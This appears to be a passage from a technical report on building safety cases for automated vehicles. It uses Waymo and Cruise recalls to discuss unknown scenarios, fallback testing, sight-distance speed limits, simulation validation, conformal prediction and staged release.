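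The developer answers a defeater by showing that it is false, unlikely or unimportant. The defeater "The list omits a type" is almost certainly true, so the developer can only make it less important. Gansch and Adee likewise say that developers of autonomous systems can never completely disregard ontological uncertainty, and that the safety case should show how they have addressed it.

### Can a safety case have a confidence level?

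One way to judge how far to trust such an argument is to give each claim a probability and calculate the confidence in the conclusion. If the conclusion needs five claims to be true and the assessor is 95% confident in each, the confidence in the conclusion is 0.95⁵, or 77%, when doubts about the claims are independent. It is 75% if the doubts never coincide and 95% if they all have the same cause. With twenty such claims, the three figures are 36%, 0% and 95%. The result therefore depends mostly on how the doubts are related, which assessors seldom know.

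Eilers and colleagues describe a different proposal, called Baconian probability after the philosopher Francis Bacon, which counts the defeaters that the developer has eliminated. A claim with five identified defeaters, three of them eliminated, would score three out of five. This avoids made-up probabilities but gives a trivial defeater the same weight as a fatal one. It also shares the flaw of coverage figures, because discovering a sixth defeater lowers the score even though the vehicle is no less safe.

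Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed calculations in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results in some cases. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Supporters can reply that assessors have to weigh their doubts somehow, and that explicit numbers at least let others criticize how they did it. Both points seem right, which suggests using the calculations only to find how much the conclusion changes when one assumption does. For example, the change from 0.6 to 1.07 deaths shows that approval depends on the fallback, whatever the true figures are, while an overall score of "93% confident" would hide this dependence.

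### Burton's iterative model

Simon Burton, a safety researcher and co-author of the gridworld study, proposed in 2022 that developers build the argument in rounds. As Eilers and colleagues summarise his model, the developer first sets a safety criterion and measures the learned component's error rate against it. The developer then looks for the causes of the errors and chooses measures to address them. These can be design changes, such as a narrower operating environment or different training conditions, or safeguards during operation, such as a plausibility check or a second calculation by a different method. The developer then measures the error rate again.

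In the gridworld study, the basic monitor was the first round and the corrected monitor the second. Unlike ordinary trial and error, this process emphasizes why errors occur, so a developer can predict where else they will occur. A falling error rate alone may mean that the developer has fixed only the examples in the test.

The loop is weak against unknown scenarios because it can start only after somebody has observed an error. Waymo's school bus recall shows how the loop works on real roads and how it can end too early.

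### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Any competent list of scenarios includes stopped school buses, and Waymo's cars usually stopped or slowed for them. But from September 2025, some cars set off again while children could still be crossing.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car forward to clear the road. Neither part of the software had produced this behaviour before the update. A test of the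 prediction software alone might have shown an improvement, and miles driven before the update supported the older features.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes before the stop arm retracts; the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
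| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

Waymo's field monitoring identified the September event, and an increased rate of such events led its engineers to the cause, which is good evidence for safety indicators. But outsiders also noticed the behaviour. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and the recall report lists 12 citations related to the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. No collisions occurred.

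The fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the road over waiting for the bus, but the incidents continued. Reuters reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents came after November 2025. NHTSA will look for the causes of these later incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

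The investigation is not finished, so the number of causes is not yet known. But at least one of the later incidents involved a remote assistant's answer as well as the driving software. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 12 January the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A developer that tested only the corrected software would not have found this problem. The safety claim was that cars wait for school buses, but the fix addressed only one reason why they had not.

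### Narrowing the operational design domain

Gansch and Adee recommend prevention before any other measure, because uncertainty that a system never encounters needs no further treatment. A developer who excludes snow, motorways or high speeds from the ODD also excludes the unknown scenarios that occur only in those conditions, without having to identify them.

A recent example occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. An uncertainty monitor would have added little, because the software had already detected the hazard and the error was in how it responded.

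Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to avoid places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, and it was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. By contrast, eight weeks passed between the first known school-bus event and the end of that software update.

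The restriction works only if someone predicts where the water will be. Controls based on the weather would fail if a pipe burst on a dry day. Any exclusion protects the vehicle only if the vehicle or its operator can tell when it has reached the limit. "No highways" is easy to enforce with a map, "no heavy rain" needs a sensor and a threshold, and "no unusual behaviour by pedestrians" cannot be enforced at all. Restricting the ODD would have prevented the Tempe crash only if it had excluded the whole road, or all driving after dark, from Uber's testing.

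### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can avoid an object without identifying it. Lidar measures the distance to whatever surface reflects its light. Software can divide the space around the car into cells, mark each as free, occupied or unobserved, and let the planner use only the free ones. Unfamiliar objects also occupy cells, whether they are a kangaroo, a sofa or a type of vehicle that did not exist during training.

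This addresses the confident misclassification that an ensemble can miss, but it has limits. Ice and shallow floodwater do not stick up from the road, so their cells may look free. Steam, spray and drifting leaves can look solid, and a car that brakes for them will often brake unnecessarily.

Moving objects are harder because the software must also predict where they will go. Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, but the software assumed that any object it could not identify would stay still. A simple alternative is to assume that any object will continue at its measured velocity. With that assumption, the software would have predicted well before the last second that she would be in the car's path.

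It would not help with a child who stands at the kerb and then runs. To cover that case, the software could assume that a person may move in any direction at up to, say, 3 metres per second. But then everyone within 6 metres of the lane could be in it two seconds later, and the car would crawl past every busy pavement. Developers have to assume that people will move less freely than this, and that assumption can be wrong in ways nobody anticipated.

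### Driving no faster than the car can see

The unobserved cells suggest a limit on speed. A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear. If it takes t seconds to react and then brakes at b, it covers vt + v²/(2b) from speed v. Setting this equal to the clear distance d and solving for v gives the highest speed from which it can stop in time:

v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

With half a second to react and braking of 6 m/s² on a dry road or 3 m/s² on a slippery one, the limits are:

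| Clear distance | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 19 km/h | 15 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 23 km/h |
| 23 m | 50 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 57 km/h |

The rule works for any stationary obstacle, known or unknown, provided the sensors detect it and the car brakes for it. At 45 mph, the highest speed Uber permitted in Tempe, the dry-road figures give a stopping distance of 44 metres. The sensors detected Herzberg at roughly 107 metres, so the car had room to stop. But a sight-distance rule alone would not have saved her, because the software did not treat her as a reason to brake.

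The calculation leaves less margin where people can emerge from the side. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The child got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but still hit her. She reported minor injuries.

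At 17 mph (27 km/h), a car with these brakes and this reaction time needs 8.6 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time for someone who steps out any closer. The road straight ahead may have been clear for much further, so a useful speed rule has to be based on the distance to the nearest gap from which somebody could appear. Beside a queue of cars, such a rule may limit the car to less than 20 km/h. Applying it on every street with parked cars would make a taxi service very slow, but applying it only near schools at the start and end of the day would slow the service much less. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given those circumstances.

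### Testing the fallback

The January school-bus incident shows why a fallback needs its own tests. The car correctly stopped and then requested help in time, but the fallback replaced the stop with an unsafe action. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it requested help.

The incident also suggests that developers could reasonably require the car to get a second opinion before acting on a "no", particularly if its own sensors still indicate flashing lights. A wrong "no" to the car's question put children at risk, whereas a wrong "yes" would have caused only a short delay. The second opinion would slow the service a little whenever "no" was the correct answer.

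AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated vehicles, published a best practice in August on training remote assistants. It covers qualification, evaluation after training, refresher and remedial training, performance measurement and interface design. It is voluntary, and training alone does not give an assessor an error rate. A developer could measure one by mixing staged requests into the assistants' ordinary work without telling them which are staged. If they answer all 300 of 300 difficult requests correctly, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1% on their error rate for such requests. The test would show little if the requests were easy or if the assistants answered them without the time pressure of a car waiting in traffic.

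The cost of false alarms determines how readily the fallback should act. Ellis and colleagues give the usual reasoning, that a needless stop probably costs less than hitting a pedestrian. The comparison can be made exact. Let p be the probability that continuing leads to a collision. If C is the cost of the collision and S the cost of a needless stop, stopping is better when

p > S / (S + C)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop when p exceeds 0.1%. On a motorway, where a sudden stop may cause a serious crash behind, a needless stop might be a tenth as bad as a collision, which would raise the threshold to 9%. A single alarm threshold would therefore be wrong on some roads. The formula also requires a value for p, and the software's estimate of p may be far too low in an unknown scenario.

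Frequent false alarms alone can also use up the safety margin. Suppose a monitor causes one needless hard stop per 100 hours, and one in 100,000 of those stops leads to a fatal crash. Those stops would cause one death per ten million hours, which already equals the EU's indicative limit without counting any crashes with unknown obstacles. The worked argument above lacks a branch for this risk.

Stopping can be unsafe even when the alarm is right, for example on a railway crossing, in rising water or in front of an ambulance. A large disturbance can also stop many cars at once. A photograph in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* shows a Waymo car halted on the road during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo added features for clearing the way because stationary cars can do harm, but those features contributed to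 the school-bus defect. A developer who reduces the risk from either stopping or moving has to check how the change affects the other risk.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most minor collisions, but it can be worse than staying put if someone is under the car. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. It recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that cars would stay stopped after such a crash.

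Fallback tests should therefore start from many different situations and include the period after the first response. A developer can also provide several fallbacks, such as slowing down, leaving a larger gap, stopping in the lane and pulling over, and have the software choose among them based on the road and traffic. Each added fallback gives the software another way to choose wrongly, so the tests have to cover that choice too.

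### Simulation as evidence

Many of these tests are too dangerous to run on a street, but developers can simulate them instead. The results count as evidence only if the simulator behaves like the real world in the respects that matter to the test. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* explains that under ISO 26262, the standard for failures of vehicle electronics, developers must qualify every part of a test tool chain that they use for safety-critical decisions. They must specify each tool's intended use and show that the tool complies with that specification.

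ISO/PAS 34506:2026 sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment for automated driving at three levels: its performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it (Highways News, *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, November 2026). The third level is easy to overlook, but a simulator that reproduces braking distances well may be useless for finding out what lidar returns in falling snow. The document can support an application under UN Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

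The usual check of a simulator's performance is to run the same test in the simulator and on a track. Suppose 20 such pairs show that the simulator overstates the final gap between car and obstacle by 0.2 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the differences are normally distributed, there is a 95% chance that the simulator will overstate the gap in a new test of the same kind by no more than about 0.7 metres. A simulated stop that leaves 0.5 metres is therefore weak evidence that the real car would not touch the obstacle.

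The margin applies to tests like the 20 pairs. If all of them took place on dry asphalt, they do not validate a simulated stop on wet leaves. This seriously limits the use of simulation for unknown scenarios, because nobody can run a paired track test of a situation that has not been identified. Simulation can still test combinations, such as a known obstacle behind a known lorry at a known angle of sun, far more often than a track could. An assessor can accept the results as evidence about unforeseen combinations of validated parts.

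### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the method from the section on monitor tests for resizing predicted regions, appears in safety arguments because it comes with a proof that does not assume the model is good.

Suppose a developer has a network that predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The developer sets aside 99 recorded pedestrians not used in training, measures the distance between each predicted and actual position, and sorts these errors. For a 90% guarantee, the developer takes the 90th smallest error, say 1.4 metres, and draws a circle of that radius around every later prediction.

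The proof is to rank the next pedestrian's error together with the other 99. If the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90%, and in that case the pedestrian is inside the circle. In general, with n examples and a permitted failure rate of α, the developer uses the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

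Independent samples from an unchanging source are exchangeable, but consecutive frames of one video are not, because neighbouring errors resemble each other. A set of 99 ordinary pedestrians and one person who behaves in a way none of them did is not exchangeable either. That person's error does not have an equal chance of taking any rank, and may well be the largest. The guarantee fails for the unknown scenario because its proof depends on the new case being exchangeable with the old ones.

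Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over all pedestrians. Suppose 1% of pedestrians cross midblock and the circle misses all of them. The overall rate can still be 90% if the circle contains 90.9% of the others. A developer can calibrate separately for midblock crossings, but only after it has thought of them and recorded enough examples.

Field data can reveal a broken guarantee if the change is large. If a new kind of behaviour makes up 5% of encounters and the circles always miss it, the success rate falls from 90% to 85.5%, which a fleet operator would soon notice. If it makes up only 0.1%, the rate falls to 89.91%, a drop nobody would notice. Adaptive versions of the method enlarge the circles after misses, so the long-run average returns to the target, but they still miss the first people who behave in the new way.

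Strong guarantees also need many examples. For a failure rate of one in a million, the rank formula requires at least 999,999 calibration cases, because with fewer, the rank it gives exceeds the number of errors in the sample. Conformal prediction is good evidence that the stated uncertainty is accurate in familiar traffic, so in the worked safety case it belongs with the evidence on known obstacles.

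### Releasing in stages

Some defeaters can only be resolved by driving on public roads, so a developer should expose few people to the system until those defeaters are resolved. A staged release might begin with safety drivers, go on to a few driverless cars in one district, and add cars, hours and roads as evidence accumulates. For each stage, the safety case needs conditions for advancing to the next stage or returning to an earlier one.

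Accident counts are too small in the early stages to serve as conditions, so developers need indicators that respond sooner. Hard braking, requests for remote help, traffic citations, complaints and near misses all occur more often than injuries. Prediction errors are especially useful for unknown scenarios. If the software logs where it expected each road user to be and where they went, the largest differences point to behaviour missing from its prediction model without anyone having to specify it first, although engineers still have to review the recordings.

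The developer can make expansion conditional on how often the fleet encounters new scenario types. Suppose the rate must be below one per 10,000 hours, with 95% confidence. The limits for failures in the previous section also apply to new scenario types. If the fleet encounters none, it needs 3.0 × 10,000, or 30,000, hours to meet the condition. If it encounters two, it needs 63,000 hours. A pilot with two new types in 50,000 hours therefore does not yet meet the condition, although its observed rate is 0.4 per 10,000 hours.

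The acceptable rate of new hazard types also depends on the size of the fleet. At one new type per 10,000 hours, 100 cars that each drive 100 hours a week will find about one a week, and 1,000 cars will find about ten. If engineers can investigate only three a week, the larger fleet will keep meeting hazards that the company has recorded but not examined. Making expansion depend on the backlog as well as the rate would prevent this. The condition for expansion also has to include a test of the search, such as planting examples for it to find, because a company could otherwise meet the condition by looking less carefully.

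Withdrawal thresholds need the same arithmetic. Suppose the safety case includes a claim that cars illegally pass at most one in 10,000 stopped school buses, and the fleet meets 5,000 a week. At that rate, the fleet would average one violation every two weeks. If the developer suspends operation near school buses after four violations in two weeks, about 2% of two-week periods would bring a needless suspension. If the real rate is five times as high, the probability of a suspension within the first two weeks is about 73%. A threshold of three would catch more real problems but cause about four times as many needless suspensions.

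Without a threshold agreed in advance, the parties argue about each case. In a letter of 20 November 2025, the Austin school district said that five incidents had occurred that month after Waymo's software updates, and asked the company to halt operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district later told Reuters that Waymo had refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The company pointed out that there had been no collisions and said it was confident that its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers.

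Waymo's comparison with human drivers is relevant, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin while it was loading on 12 January. But unlike one driver's mistake, a defect can affect every car in a fleet, and the operator can restrict all the cars at once. Halting near schools for a few hours a day, as the district requested, would have disrupted Waymo's service little compared with a general withdrawal. That was the better policy until someone had shown that the fix worked.

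Waymo responded more cautiously when its cars entered freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, either because they had not recognised the zone or because they had prioritised avoiding another hazard.

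Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had identified and addressed the root causes. Starting on 16 June, it updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June. The April measures had concentrated on planned closures that could be mapped. The events in May involved cones on the road and a conflict between hazards, which a map of planned closures would not resolve. Before lifting a restriction, a developer should therefore test situations that share the suspected cause but differ from the original incident. An assessor can choose some of these situations, as with the withheld categories in a monitor test.
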